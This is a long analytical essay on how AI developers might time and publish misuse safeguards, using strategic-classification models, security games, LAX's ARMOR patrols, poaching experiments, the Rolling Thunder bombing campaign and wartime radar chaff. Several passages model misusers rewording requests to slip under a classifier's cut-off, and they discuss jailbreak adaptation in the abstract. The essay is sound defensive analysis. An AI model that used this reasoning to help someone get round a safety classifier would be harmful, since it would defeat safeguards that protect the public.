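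The lower cut-off creates a safety margin like the one on Fable 5, but the classifier now blocks some harmless requests from honest users, such as one that scores 50. The sender can reword that request, as the misuser does, until it scores 44. If every honest user whose request scores between 45 and 60 did this, the classifier would make no mistakes. But many won't know how, or will give up after one refusal. If honest users lower their scores by only 5 points, the classifier still blocks the requests that started between 50 and 60.

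Misusers gain nothing from knowing that the cut-off is 45, because it already assumes they will lower their scores as far as they are willing to. Honest users do gain, since they learn how much they have to change. This depends on the developer being right that misusers will lower their scores by at most 15 points. A misuser who wants the answer badly enough to go to twice the trouble can lower her score by 30 points, and the cut-off would then have to be 30.

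The model also suggests which features a classifier should use. Hardt and colleagues show that, for a broad class of assumptions about the effort or loss involved in changing features, the rule-maker does just as well by ignoring those that people can change without either. In their example, a spammer's message contains a link to malicious software. Removing the link might get the message past the filter, but it would make the message much less useful to the spammer, so the link is a good feature to judge by. In a request to an AI model, the stated purpose is easy to invent, but the technical details are harder to drop because the misuser needs the answer to cover them.

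The right cut-off is easy to calculate with a single score. But Hardt and colleagues prove that for arbitrary costs, even a nearly optimal rule is in general too hard to compute. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to rules that only need to be better than any small variation on them. These results concern the hardest cases, and a rough rule may work well enough for a developer. But a developer whose users can disguise requests in thousands of ways shouldn't expect to calculate the ideal margin.

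### When hiding the rule backfires

A developer might hope to avoid the stricter cut-off by keeping the rule secret. Hardt and colleagues doubt that this is reliable, because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied what happens when people have to guess a hidden rule from other people's results, as loan applicants do. They define the price of opacity as

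$$\text{err}(f,\hat f)-\text{err}(f,f)$$

where $\hat f$ is what people believe the rule to be. The first term is the share of wrong decisions when people respond to their guess, and the second is the share when they respond to the real rule. If the difference is positive, hiding the rule has made the decisions worse.

In the same example, the developer could hide the cut-off of 45. An honest user whose request scores 55 then guesses that blocking starts at 50. She rewords the request until it scores 49, and the classifier blocks it. If she had known the real cut-off, she would have reworded it to score 44 and received an answer. A misuser whose request scores 65 fails either way, because she would have to lower the score by more than 20 points even if she knew the cut-off.

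Ghalme and colleagues prove that, in their model, hiding a given rule can turn an acceptance into a rejection but never the reverse. Anyone who gets accepted by guessing has found a change worth making, and someone who knew the rule could have made the same change. A developer who cares only about stopping misuse therefore loses nothing by hiding the rule. Hiding it harms honest users who are wrongly refused, but the developer is worse off only if it also counts those refusals as errors.

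Whether hiding the rule increases errors overall depends on which people are rejected as a result. Ghalme and colleagues show that secrecy is certain to raise the error rate if the share of people whose outcome it changes is more than twice the error rate under the published rule. Suppose the published rule gets 3% of cases wrong, and hiding it changes the result in 10%. At most 3 of those 10 percentage points can be corrections of earlier mistakes, so at least 7 are new mistakes, and the error rate rises by at least 4 points. Below that limit, secrecy can raise or lower the error rate.

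Ghalme and colleagues also ran simulations with 20,222 records from Prosper, a website where people lend to each other. Simulated applicants could alter six details, such as the amount they asked for, and learned about the rule from a sample of other people's results. With small samples, hiding the rule lowered accuracy by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 examples each, the loss was still about 4 points, because many applicants changed the right details but stopped just short of the cut-off. The researchers describe one applicant who would have received a loan on her real details. Nearly everyone she knew on the site had been turned down, so she altered her application and lost the loan.

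These results concern a firm that hides a rule it has already made strict, but a developer could instead hide a looser one. With a secret cut-off of 60, honest users below 60 wouldn't have to reword anything, and the classifier would stop every misuser who didn't disguise her request. Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge that a simple hidden rule sometimes beats the best published one. Anthropic made a similar argument for its silent restriction, which it said it could target more narrowly. Unlike the strict rule, however, the looser one works only while it stays secret. Once misusers learn that the cut-off is 60, anything that started below 75 gets through.

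The loan model also differs from a chatbot in how people learn. Its applicants see a fixed sample of results and then apply once. Someone who probes an AI model can choose each request based on the last refusal, so she should learn more per attempt, although she never sees the scores.

People may respond poorly to a rule even when it is published. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) models people who misjudge how much weight a classifier gives to each feature, and so put too much effort into some features and too little into others. The paper's user studies suggest that real people have these biases. The mistakes can help or hurt the firm using the classifier, so a developer can't assume that confused users are easier to deal with than well-informed ones.

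### One guard and two targets

Strategic classification suits a rule that a machine applies to every case. When a defender has too few guards to protect every target, researchers use a security game instead. The defender commits to a policy first, and the attacker watches long enough to learn it before choosing a target.

Suppose a defender has one guard and two targets, worth 10 and 5. When a target is attacked, the defender loses its full value if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. If the attacker knows that the guard always stands at the first target, he attacks the second, and the defender loses 5.

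The defender can do better by choosing at random each day. If the guard is at the first target with probability *p*, an attack there costs the defender 10(1 − *p*) on average, and an attack on the second target costs 5*p*. The attacker picks whichever is larger, so the defender should make them equal:

$$10(1-p)=5p \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\tfrac{2}{3}$$

The expected loss is then 10/3, or about 3.3, whichever target he attacks.

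| Guard's schedule | What the attacker knows | Best target to attack | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at the first target | The schedule | Second | 5 |
| Each target half the time | The odds | First | 5 |
| First target two-thirds of the time | The odds | Either | About 3.3 |
| First target two-thirds of the time | Where the guard is today | Whichever is unguarded | About 6.7 |

Placing the guard by a fair coin toss is as bad as never moving the guard, because it leaves the valuable target unguarded too often. The defender can publish the odds but must hide each day's choice, as the last row shows. An attacker who learns the guard's position each day takes 5 on two days out of three and 10 on the other, which is worse for the defender than a guard who openly stays in one place.

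The example also shows how long a secret must last to be useful. Suppose an attacker strikes every day, and the defender secretly keeps the guard at the first target. Until the attacker discovers this, he goes for the target worth 10 and gets nothing. Afterwards he takes 5 a day. Over 30 days, the defender would lose about 100 with the published random schedule, and would lose less with the secret fixed guard only if the secret lasted more than 10 days. If the attacker can find out in a day or two, the defender should publish the odds and not worry about leaks.

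A defender often doesn't know whether an attacker is watching. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) shows that in one class of security games, the best policy to commit to in public is also a sound policy against an attacker who hasn't seen it. Committing in public can even help the defender, because it changes what the other side finds worth doing. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) gives a small example in which the leader gets a payoff of 2 if both sides move at once, and 3.5 after openly committing to play two options with equal odds.

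### Which AI safeguards work like guards

Human review of suspicious accounts is the part of AI enforcement that most resembles a patrol. Reviewers can't read everything, so a developer has to choose which conversations they examine. It could announce that they will review one in 20 flagged accounts each week, chosen at random with more weight on dangerous subjects, as long as nobody can find out which accounts are next. A misuser who knows the odds still can't avoid them, and she will probably be reviewed if she needs many weeks of help.

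Unlike airport guards, classifiers can check every request, so a developer gains little by making them block requests at random. Suppose a classifier blocked a dangerous request two times out of three. Those odds would frighten an attacker at an airport, but a chatbot user who is refused can just ask again. Her chance of getting at least one answer in three attempts is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. Random enforcement deters people only if being caught has consequences for them, such as losing an account they can't easily replace.

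A visible refusal also reveals the day's choice for that request, which the airport attacker can't learn without risking arrest. Each decision reveals this information even if the developer doesn't publish its policy.

### Random patrols at Los Angeles airport

Police at Los Angeles International Airport put a security game into practice in August 2007. They had too few officers to check every road into the airport, so they used a program called ARMOR to decide where to set up vehicle checkpoints. In November they also began using it to assign dog teams to the eight terminals.

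Before ARMOR, the police ran one checkpoint a day and left it in place all day. They followed a fixed, repeating sequence, so someone who took notes could predict which road would be clear. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, add that the sequence did not reflect which targets mattered most.

ARMOR starts from estimates of how much damage an attack by each route would do and how likely a checkpoint is to catch the attacker. It accounts for several types of attacker, such as a well-financed terrorist and an amateur, calculates the best probability of using each possible arrangement of checkpoints, and then draws one at random. With three possible checkpoints, two of which protect valuable targets, it might choose those two together 70% of the time and each of the other pairs 15% of the time. Officers can overrule the draw, but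 the program warns them if they force an arrangement it would rarely choose, because frequent overrides would bring back a pattern.

According to Taylor and colleagues, television and newspaper coverage of the system didn't weaken it, because the calculations already assume that attackers watch the airport and know the odds. Some experts thought the publicity was useful because it might deter attackers.

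The strongest figures come from the model itself, which Pita and colleagues used to calculate that three dog teams placed by ARMOR would protect the airport better than six placed uniformly at random. The calculation assumes that the damage estimates are right and that attackers choose their best option. Taylor and colleagues also cite laboratory experiments in which volunteers tried to steal gold guarded by pirates, who stood in for the airport police. ARMOR's schedules beat uniformly random ones in every condition, whether the players could see the guards' odds perfectly, partly or not at all.

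Evidence from the airport is weaker. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints, including 22 guns in one car, and made five arrests. But the police had also received more money and were running several checkpoints a day instead of one, so they would probably have found more weapons under the old sequence too. It is also impossible to count the attacks that ARMOR may have prevented. A press report reproduced by Teamcore (2008), the research group behind ARMOR, notes that the airport had seen no terrorist incidents since the system started, but that it is hard to prove the system was the reason. Developers have the same difficulty showing that a published restriction deters misusers.

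### Players who learned over five rounds

Real attackers return and remember what worked. Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *A Game of Thrones*, tested this with volunteers recruited online, who played poachers trying to trap hippos in a wildlife park. Nine rangers each guarded one of the park's 25 squares. The prize for a successful trap rose with the number of animals in the square and fell with the distance the player had to travel. Players could see each square's prize, the penalty for being caught there and the probability of meeting a ranger, but not where the rangers were that day.

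Each group played five rounds, about four days apart. Between rounds, the researchers changed the rangers' odds in response to how the group had played. They compared several methods of predicting the players' next moves and recruited new people for each one, so nobody had experience from another group. Each group started with 42 to 49 people, and on average 38 played all five rounds. Players earned about $7.60 on average, with a bonus based on how well they did.

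In the next round, 75.2% of players chose a similar square after a successful attack, compared with 52.45% after a failed one. Squares counted as similar if they were alike in animals, distance, penalty and the chance of meeting a ranger. Failure therefore changed behaviour, but about half of the players who had just been caught still made a similar choice.

Part of the gap between the two percentages may reflect players' existing preferences rather than learning. A player who prefers lightly guarded squares will succeed more often and will also keep choosing them. Comparing players who picked the same square at the same odds would separate the two effects, because only chance decided which of them met a ranger.

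The players also consistently treated low and moderate chances of meeting a ranger as smaller than they were, and high chances as larger. If misusers do the same, a developer that announces a small chance of detection will deter fewer of them than it would if they weighed the risk accurately, and one that announces a large chance will deter more.

The defenders also made instructive mistakes. In the first round, the rangers used a cautious policy designed to limit the worst possible loss. For the second round, most of the methods used the first round's attacks to predict the next ones, and all of those did significantly worse than the cautious policy would have. In one park layout, one of these methods scored −5.26 in the second round, while the cautious policy scored −0.18. The players had faced only a few combinations of risk and reward by then, so their choices were weak evidence of how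 they would respond to new ones.

SHARP, a method that Kar and colleagues designed to avoid this, gave early data less weight and accounted for whether each player had succeeded. It scored −0.1 in that round and beat the other methods throughout. This gives AI developers a reason to be careful about redesigning a restriction around the first few jailbreaks that people report. A patch that closely fits those attempts may leave open approaches that nobody has tried yet.

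The experiment can't show whether warning people about a new defence or introducing it in stages helps them, because every group saw the new odds at the start of each round and played against the earlier defences before the final one. The players were also following a published policy, so they had less to discover than someone probing a classifier.

### Changing the defence before attackers notice

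*When Security Games Go Green* (Fang, Stone and Tambe, 2015) comes closest to a formal treatment of timing. It models poachers who can't watch the rangers constantly and so respond to an average of the rangers' recent policies. As a result, they react late when the rangers change their policy.

In one of their examples, a ranger can guard one of two equally valuable areas each day. All last year she chose between them with equal odds and caught half the snares. Poachers update their plans every two weeks. In January she guards only the first area for two weeks. The poachers still believe in last year's odds and put half their snares there, so she catches 50%. They then notice the change and put all their snares in the second area, but she switches to that area on the same day and catches 100%. Over the month she catches 75%, with no more guards than before.

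The gain comes entirely from surprise. If she had published the timetable on New Year's Day, the poachers would have put every snare in the area she wasn't guarding, and she would have caught none. Publishing the equal odds would not have reduced her catch. An advance announcement is therefore harmful when it reveals where and when the gaps will be, but not when it describes a policy that already allows for informed attackers. Fang and colleagues add that the poachers would adapt further, so the ranger can't rely on one surprise for long.

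A developer that tightens a restriction in steps adds protection at each step without removing it elsewhere. In the scoring example, suppose the developer lowers the cut-off from 60 to 55 in the first month, 50 in the second and 45 in the third. A misuser can still lower a request's score by up to 15 points. Dangerous requests that started between 60 and 70 can get through in the first month, and those that started between 60 and 65 can get through in the second. In the third month none can, just as if the developer had lowered the cut-off straight to 45.

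In this model, tightening in steps leaves protection partial for two months but does no lasting damage, because misusers always take off 15 points. The claim that gradual tightening trains misusers implies that this number rises. If two months of practice on the weaker cut-offs taught them to take off 20 points, requests between 60 and 65 would get through in the third month, and the developer would have to lower the cut-off to 40 to block them. To blame this on the steps, one would also have to show that misusers would have learned less from two months of failing against a cut-off of 45.

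Weak early steps may help misusers adapt, because the attempts that succeed show them which approach to develop. Someone who meets only refusals has less to build on. But weak early steps may also leave misusers unprepared for later ones. Kar's players tended to stay with whatever had just worked, and a misuser who does that will have tuned her method to a cut-off that the developer is about to change. The models can't settle this, because Hardt and colleagues treat the effort a disguise takes as fixed, and Fang and colleagues assume attackers can fall behind but never improve.

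### Research on AI safeguards

A limited search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that let users adapt to a stepwise, tiered or escalating AI safeguard and measured the results, and none that directly tested the timing of a restriction. Anthropic's test of its access tiers used one of its own models as the attacker, and FAR.AI tried a fixed set of jailbreaks against safeguards that stayed the same.

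*Beyond Training* (2026) rates 20 ways of governing a model while it is in use by how well each holds up against users who try to defeat it. It considers 13 adequate against users with few resources, six against moderately capable users, and three against the most capable, such as intelligence services. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, but they are consistent with the scoring model, in which a cut-off that stops someone who can lower a score by 15 points fails against someone who can lower it by 30.

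*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a different kind of tier. Learners would get small, open models that lack dangerous abilities, while researchers and businesses would get more capable ones, with identity checks and monitoring at the upper end. Rewording a request can't bring out an ability that a model doesn't have, so misusers would have much less to learn at the lowest tier. They would have to target the identity checks instead.

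In an update on technical safeguards, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) recommends continually testing and refining safeguards because the ways people try to misuse models keep changing. Repeated testing would show whether a safeguard is getting weaker, but without a comparison group it wouldn't show whether an announcement or a gradual introduction was the cause.

Researchers could get that comparison by adapting the poaching experiment. They could pay volunteers to get a forbidden but harmless answer out of a chatbot, such as the ending of a crime novel. One group would face the strictest rule from the start, a second would reach it in three steps, and a third would get a week's notice of it. All three would need the same total practice time, because otherwise any difference between them might only show that practice helps. The experiment would also need more people than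 Kar and colleagues had. If each person either succeeds or fails against the final rule, groups of 38 would be enough to reliably detect only differences of about 30 percentage points or more, and the effect of a week's notice could easily be smaller.

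## Gradual bombing under known limits: North Vietnam, 1965–1968

Nobody has run an experiment like that, but Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam from March 1965 to October 1968, raises a similar question. The United States increased the bombing in small steps, kept its aircraft away from many of the most valuable targets, and paused several times. Admiral U.S. Grant Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, believed that the slow pace gave the enemy time to adapt. Others, including the political scientist Robert Pape, have argued that bombing could have achieved little at any pace.

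### Why the bombing grew slowly

North Vietnam was sending soldiers and supplies to communist forces that were fighting the American-backed government of South Vietnam. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's 1972 staff study, *Bombing As a Policy Tool in Vietnam*, lists five aims for the bombing: to reduce this flow, punish the North for it, break the North's will, influence negotiations, and raise American and South Vietnamese morale. The study concludes that the bombing achieved only the aim of punishing the North.

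By 1968, the United States had bombed North Vietnam for longer than it had ever bombed any country, according to Clodfelter (2015) in *The Limits of Airpower or the Limits of Strategy*. President Johnson's planners assumed that Ho Chi Minh, the North's leader, valued his country's few factories. Clodfelter writes that they expected him to stop supporting the war as the bombs came closer to those factories. The threat would work only while the factories were still standing, so the plan required sparing the best targets.

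The planners knew that gradual bombing would put less pressure on the North than a heavy attack at the outset. The Pentagon Papers' *Air War in the North*, part of the Defense Department's once-secret history of the war, explains that they accepted this because they thought all-out bombing was far more likely to widen the war. They also wanted to be able to stop or speed up the bombing depending on how the North reacted.

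The bombing began with a few targets in the southern part of North Vietnam and moved north in stages. By mid-1965, attacks on major targets had risen from one or two a week to ten or twelve. Officials in Washington approved the targets one week at a time.

From August 1965, the areas around Hanoi and the main port, Haiphong, became sanctuaries from American bombing, as did a zone next to the Chinese border. By the end of October, American aircraft had hit 126 of the 240 targets on the Joint Chiefs of Staff's list. Of the remaining 114, 75 were in the sanctuaries. The North Vietnamese could presumably work out these limits from where the bombs fell.

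The longest pause lasted 37 days, from 24 December 1965 to 31 January 1966, and was meant partly to test whether the North would negotiate. Later truces at Christmas, New Year and Tet (the Vietnamese new year) lasted only days. The Joint Chiefs objected to them because the North used the time to move supplies. During the 1967 Tet truce, the North moved so much that Johnson resumed the bombing.

### How North Vietnam adapted

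The North Vietnamese usually replaced bombed bridges with ferries, pontoons or shallow crossings instead of rebuilding them. They built miles of bypass roads around places where a single hit could block traffic, and kept repair materials and workers nearby. Traffic moved at night, in bad weather and under camouflage. The government also replaced large barracks and depots with small, hidden ones.

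All this took a lot of labour. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee cites estimates that by 1968 between 475,000 and 600,000 civilians were repairing bomb damage. About 40,000 Chinese workers were thought to be helping maintain roads and railways. But many North Vietnamese had been underemployed, and the bombing had put 33,000 industrial workers out of a job, so the country still had enough people to continue the war.

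North Vietnam's allies more than covered its material losses. JASON, a group of scientists who advised the U.S. government, calculated in 1967 that China and the Soviet Union had sent almost $600 million in economic aid and another $1 billion in military aid since the bombing began. This was more than four times the value of what the bombs had destroyed.

While the bombers were still far from Hanoi, the North multiplied its anti-aircraft guns and radars, enlarged its fighter force, and installed Soviet missiles. The sanctuaries protected some of these defences. In August 1965, Washington gave pilots general permission to attack missile sites, except those in the sanctuaries. American aircraft didn't attack the important fighter base at Phuc Yen until October 1967.

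### The attack on the fuel

The campaign against fuel is the best-documented test of whether advance warning made a difference. North Vietnam had no oil wells or refineries. In 1965 it imported about 170,000 tons of fuel, nearly all of it shipped from the Soviet Union through Haiphong. It kept 97% of its storage capacity at 13 sites.

In November 1965 the Joint Chiefs proposed destroying the nine fuel sites that American aircraft had not yet hit. They expected the North to need several months to find another way to import fuel in bulk. They also warned against delay, because photographs from August showed the North burying small fuel tanks in groups of 16 to 120, apparently working around the clock.

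Johnson approved the attack in late May 1966, after putting it off in March because of a political crisis in South Vietnam. In June he waited again while a Canadian diplomat visited Hanoi. Bad weather then delayed the attack to 25 June, but the Joint Chiefs cancelled the order after details appeared on a news wire. The aircraft attacked on 29 June, more than seven months after the proposal.

At first the attack looked like a great success. It apparently destroyed the Hanoi storage site and about 80% of the one at Haiphong, with the loss of one aircraft. Time magazine reported that the North had only eight weeks of fuel reserves left. But the CIA's *The Effects of Bombing Petroleum Storage Terminals in North Vietnam* put the reserves at 78,200 tons, enough for 156 days at 500 tons a day, though this may include fuel that had already burned.

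Johnson gave first priority to destroying the fuel system. By the end of July, American aircraft had destroyed 70% of the capacity at the large sites but only 7% at the known small ones. The table combines these results with an earlier CIA estimate and a later one in the Pentagon Papers.

| Date | Capacity at large sites | Capacity at dispersed sites | Days' supply if all were full |
|---|---|---|---|
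| Before the attack | About 182,000 tons | About 8,000 tons | 380 |
| End of July 1966 | About 50,000 tons | About 25,000 tons | 150 |
| End of 1966 | About 26,000 tons | 58,000 to 68,000 tons | 168 to 188 |

The estimates may have counted small sites differently, and some of the apparent growth in dispersed storage may only reflect better intelligence. Still, the estimates suggest that total capacity recovered slightly in the second half of the year, even though the large sites lost about half of the capacity they had left after July.

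Imports also continued. Tankers stopped offshore and unloaded into barges, usually at night, and more fuel arrived in drums that were easy to hide. In September the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency reported no evidence of a shortage. Supplies kept moving south, and Ho used the attacks to ask his allies for more help.

The delay clearly helped the North prepare, but an attack in November might not have stopped the war in the South. JASON estimated that trucks in Laos, on the main supply route to the South, used less than 5% of the North's fuel, or at most 25 tons a day. Even the 8,000 tons of dispersed storage that the CIA knew about, if full, could have supplied those trucks for 320 days. This estimate is generous, since other vehicles burned fuel bringing the supplies to Laos, but the North could have cut civilian use and other transport long before it had to stop those trucks.

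### Sharp's argument and Pape's

Military leaders disliked the slow pace from the beginning. According to the Pentagon Papers, the Joint Chiefs consistently argued that only a dramatic and forceful attack would affect the North's will. Maxwell Taylor, the ambassador in Saigon, complained that the early raids must have seemed like "a few isolated thunderclaps". *Rolling Thunder*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that Sharp said the North Vietnamese probably hadn't noticed the planes.

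The Joint Chiefs' plan of November 1965 would have destroyed most of the important fixed targets within three or four months. Sharp predicted in January 1966 that a properly run campaign would bring the enemy to negotiations or make the insurgency wither. The Pentagon Papers describe his proposal a year later to destroy the whole military and industrial base around Hanoi and Haiphong.

The Air Force's official histories take a similar view. The foreword to Van Staaveren's *Gradual Failure* (2002) describes the first two years as the service's lowest point, when it flew under more restraints and achieved less than ever before. The foreword to Thompson's *Gradualism on Trial* (2000) blames gradualism for the loss of many lives and aircraft, and praises the Air Force for avoiding it in the Gulf War.

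These critics argue both that the bombing grew too slowly and that it left out the best targets. The two problems are hard to separate, as they were with xAI's stepwise restrictions on Grok, because a measure introduced slowly is usually also incomplete for a while. In March 1966 the CIA estimated that almost 80% of the North's modern industry was still effectively protected from attack. If bombing that industry would have ended the war, the limits on targets could explain the failure even if the North had not adapted at all.

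Pape disputes that it would have ended the war. He argues that the North's economy and way of fighting left little for bombing to disrupt. Modern industry produced only about 12% of national output, and the Joint Chiefs found just eight industrial sites worth including on their first target list. Most weapons came from abroad. Until the North turned to conventional warfare, its forces in the South mostly fought on foot, found much of what they needed locally, and could avoid battle when supplies ran low.

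The CIA and the defence secretary's office later estimated that the communist forces in the South needed only 10 to 15 truckloads of supplies a day from the North. They also thought that bombing destroyed 20 to 35% of the supplies passing through Laos. At the higher loss rate, the North had to send about 23 truckloads a day for 15 to arrive. The eight extra truckloads would not have strained the roads, because the North used less than 15% of their capacity. The Joint Chiefs disagreed, believing that the North could not replace its losses.

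Electricity is a better test than fuel because a power station, unlike fuel, can't be split up and buried. By May 1967 American aircraft had destroyed 87% of the North's generating capacity, so preparation had not prevented the damage. Yet the CIA found that month that the bombing had not materially reduced the country's ability to support the war. The North evidently could fight without most of its electricity. A defender of Sharp could reply that two years of warning had helped the North arrange substitutes.

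Some writers cite Pape for the opposite view. In the newsletter *Air War Vietnam*, dimarcol attributes to him the view that the gradual pace deprived the campaign of the shock it needed. Pape could consistently believe that slow bombing frightens people less and that faster bombing would also have failed.

The evidence supports Pape on the campaign's main result, because the North needed little of what the bombs could destroy. The critics of gradualism have a better case on aircraft losses. The bombing's slow move northward gave the North time to install missiles and guns that it later used against the bombers.

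### The risk of a wider war

Johnson limited the bombing because he feared that China or the Soviet Union might join the war. The United States had misjudged China's intentions in Korea, with catastrophic results. In January 1966 the under-secretary of state, George Ball, warned Johnson that sustained bombing would probably lead to war with China within six to nine months. He wrote that China would enter the war if the bombing crossed a certain limit, and that the United States would learn where that limit was only by crossing it.

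Ball also thought that bombing gradually would only postpone the danger, because the bombing would escalate by itself. Each extension would lead the North to install more missiles, which American pilots would then have to attack to protect themselves. Soviet and Chinese technicians operated many of the missile sites, so these attacks would kill them.

The bombing resumed and expanded, and no open war with China followed. Johnson may still have been right to worry, since his restraint may have kept China out, and a faster campaign would have tested the limit at much greater risk. However, the intelligence agencies had thought that China would probably stay out even if the United States bombed the fuel sites, so he may have been able to attack them earlier.

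### The campaigns of 1972

Supporters of Sharp's view often point to 1972, when President Nixon bombed the North more heavily and with fewer limits. Operation Linebacker I ran from May to October, and Linebacker II followed in December. The United States signed a peace agreement the next month.

But *The Limits of Air Power*, a summary of Clodfelter's book of that name, gives three differences between Johnson's bombing and Nixon's besides the pace. Nixon sought only terms on which the United States could leave, whereas Johnson had wanted a stable, independent South Vietnam. Better relations with China and the Soviet Union gave Nixon more freedom to bomb. The North had also launched a conventional invasion that spring, and its tanks and heavy artillery needed a steady supply of fuel and ammunition.

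The Senate Foreign Relations Committee published its study on 12 October, while Linebacker I was still under way. By then the United States had also mined the North's harbours. According to the study, the North would probably adapt again and continue supporting the war, but its ability to fight large conventional battles might fall considerably. On this view, bombing had become more effective partly because the North now needed more supplies.

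The comparison also counts against the idea that gradual pressure teaches an opponent lasting defences. By 1972 the North Vietnamese had more than three years' experience of repairing, hiding and dispersing under attack. If that experience had made them permanently harder to hurt, the later campaigns should have been less effective than Rolling Thunder. The North Vietnamese may have let some precautions lapse after the bombing stopped in 1968, and a new way of fighting could also have made the old ones less useful.

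### What carries over to AI restrictions

None of these histories applies Rolling Thunder to AI, and the likeness is limited. The clearest parallel is that a series of steps can reveal the next one. The North started burying fuel tanks about a year before the main attack, when it could see that the large storage sites were among the obvious remaining targets. A developer that restricts one subject at a time, starting with the most dangerous, may similarly warn people interested in the next subject. The warning helps them only if they can store what they want, as is possible with fuel and training data.

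A developer can also cut off the supply of its product, whereas the United States could only try to destroy fuel that the Soviet Union kept sending. In this respect, the developer's position is closer to the Soviet Union's. If Moscow had stopped the tankers, barges and drums would have been useless, and the North would have had to live on its stocks until it found another supplier. For a misuser, the other supplier would be a competing or open-weight model.

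Bombing also had to change Ho Chi Minh's mind to achieve one of its aims, breaking the North's will. A safeguard only has to withhold the answer, so it can work even if the user remains as determined as ever. JASON concluded that a direct attack on a society tends to unite people behind their government. A refused request should not provoke a reaction on that scale.

Johnson escalated slowly to avoid a war with China. A developer that tightens a classifier overnight runs no comparable risk, though it may disrupt the work of honest users who would have benefited from notice. It also faces a less organised opponent. North Vietnam could order several hundred thousand people to repair roads, whereas most misusers have to find their own workaround or buy one.

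## A secret measure and an announced one: radar chaff and airport metal detectors

North Vietnam could prepare for the attack on its fuel because the Americans took months to carry it out. Germany had no such warning in July 1943, when Britain suddenly began using chaff, a method of blinding radar that it had held back for more than a year. In January 1973, by contrast, the United States openly required airlines to search every passenger. Chaff and the airport searches help show how long a surprise lasts and whether a measure can keep working once everyone knows about it.

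### Foil against radar

German defenders relied on radar to find British bombers at night. A controller on the ground followed the echo of one bomber and directed a fighter towards it until the fighter's crew could find the bomber by sight or with their own radar. The defenders also used radar to aim many of their anti-aircraft guns and searchlights.

Window was the British code name for bundles of metallised paper strips. Thrown from an aircraft, a bundle spreads into a cloud. Strips cut to suit a radar's wavelength reflect its signal strongly, so the cloud can look like a bomber on the screen. When hundreds of bombers each drop a bundle every minute, false echoes fill the screen and the controller can no longer pick out a real aircraft.

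### Why Britain waited

The Chiefs of Staff, who headed Britain's armed forces, approved Window in April 1942. They withdrew approval after Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, pointed out that Window would also affect night fighters' radar. If Germany copied it, British fighters might be unable to stop German bombers.

Britain kept the secret badly. People throughout the Royal Air Force gossiped about Window, and it inspired a cartoon in the *Daily Mirror*. Officials tried to repair the damage by spreading a rumour that the trials had failed. By the end of October 1942, British scientific intelligence was certain that the Germans fully understood the principle. Germany had developed its own version, called Düppel, and had not used it either.

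The scientist Sir Henry Tizard argued that Britain should use Window immediately because there was no secret left to protect. Fighter Command still feared German retaliation, and a meeting in November postponed the decision. Another meeting in April 1943 recommended starting on 1 May, although it had just become clear that the factories were making too few strips, and making them the wrong size. The Chiefs of Staff delayed Window again, until after the invasion of Sicily.

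Sir Charles Portal, the head of the air force, estimated how many bombers Window might have saved each side since April. Britain had lost 682 long-range bombers and might have saved 230 of them, while Germany had lost 26 and might have saved 16. On 15 July Churchill took responsibility for the decision to use Window, despite the civil defence minister's worries, and Bomber Command received permission to use it from 23 July.

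### The losses over Hamburg

On the night of 24 July, 791 bombers set out for Hamburg. The British intercepted radio messages between confused German controllers and pilots, and bomber crews saw searchlights sweeping the sky aimlessly. Twelve bombers, or 1.5%, failed to return. In the last six heavy raids on Hamburg before Window, the British had lost 6.1% of the aircraft sent. According to a New Zealand official history published by NZETC, those earlier raids had achieved comparatively little.

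At the old rate, about 48 bombers would have been lost that night, about 36 more than were. An Air Ministry calculation from the same week put the number saved by Window at 78, which doesn't fit its own percentages.

Bomber Command returned to Hamburg three times in the next nine days. The raids destroyed much of the city and killed tens of thousands of people.

| Raids | Aircraft sent | Failed to return |
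|---|---|---|
| Ruhr campaign, March to July, before Window | 18,506 | 4.7% |
| Hamburg, 24 July | 791 | 1.5% |
| Hamburg, 27 July | 787 | 2.2% |
| Hamburg, 29 July | 777 | 3.5% |
| Hamburg, 2 August | 740 | 4.0% |
| Berlin, three raids, 23 August to 3 September | 1,719 | 7.2% |
| All major raids on Germany, 24 July to mid-November | 17,021 | 4.1% |

Bomber losses rose with every raid on Hamburg, but German adaptation to chaff was only one possible reason. Repeated attacks on one city usually brought heavier losses as the defenders concentrated there, and the bombers flew into violent thunderstorms on 2 August.

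### How German night fighting changed

On 25 July, during a raid on Essen, the Germans realised that Britain was using Window. By the second large raid on Hamburg, two nights later, controllers had stopped guiding each fighter to a particular bomber. Instead they broadcast a running commentary on the course and height of the whole bomber stream, and pilots searched for targets by eye.

When Window blinded their radar, the Germans already had a suitable tactic. Historic Wings (2012) dates the introduction of *Wilde Sau* ("Wild Boar") to 3 July, three weeks before Window. Single-seat day fighters flew above a city under attack and dived on bombers visible against the lights below. Weapons and Warfare describes the tactic as a successful last resort, although Josef Kammhuber, who had built up the older system, wanted to keep close radar control.

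A month after Hamburg, the new German methods were working well. On 23 August the German commentary named Berlin as the probable target more than an hour before the attack was due to begin, and controllers soon ordered all night fighters there. Bomber Command lost 123 aircraft in three raids on the city, at least 80 of them to fighters. In a raid on Berlin in March, without Window, it had lost 5.6% of the aircraft sent.

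Window still had some value. Excluding the four Hamburg raids, the loss rate for the period was about 4.4%, slightly below the Ruhr figure, even though many of the later raids went much deeper into Germany. The share of bombers that came back damaged also fell, from 11.5% to 6.6%. Radar-controlled guns had become less accurate, though many of the later targets also had fewer guns.

The small, fast Mosquito bombers offer a rough comparison. They flew many independent, widely dispersed raids, so Window did not protect them. Their loss rate on those raids rose from about 1% during the Ruhr campaign to 1.6% afterwards, while the heavy bombers' rate fell. But the first figure is based on only two lost aircraft. Loss rates could also change for reasons unrelated to radar, such as crew experience. A history published by the Government of Canada attributes the Canadian bomber group's poor results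 in the Ruhr campaign mainly to inexperience.

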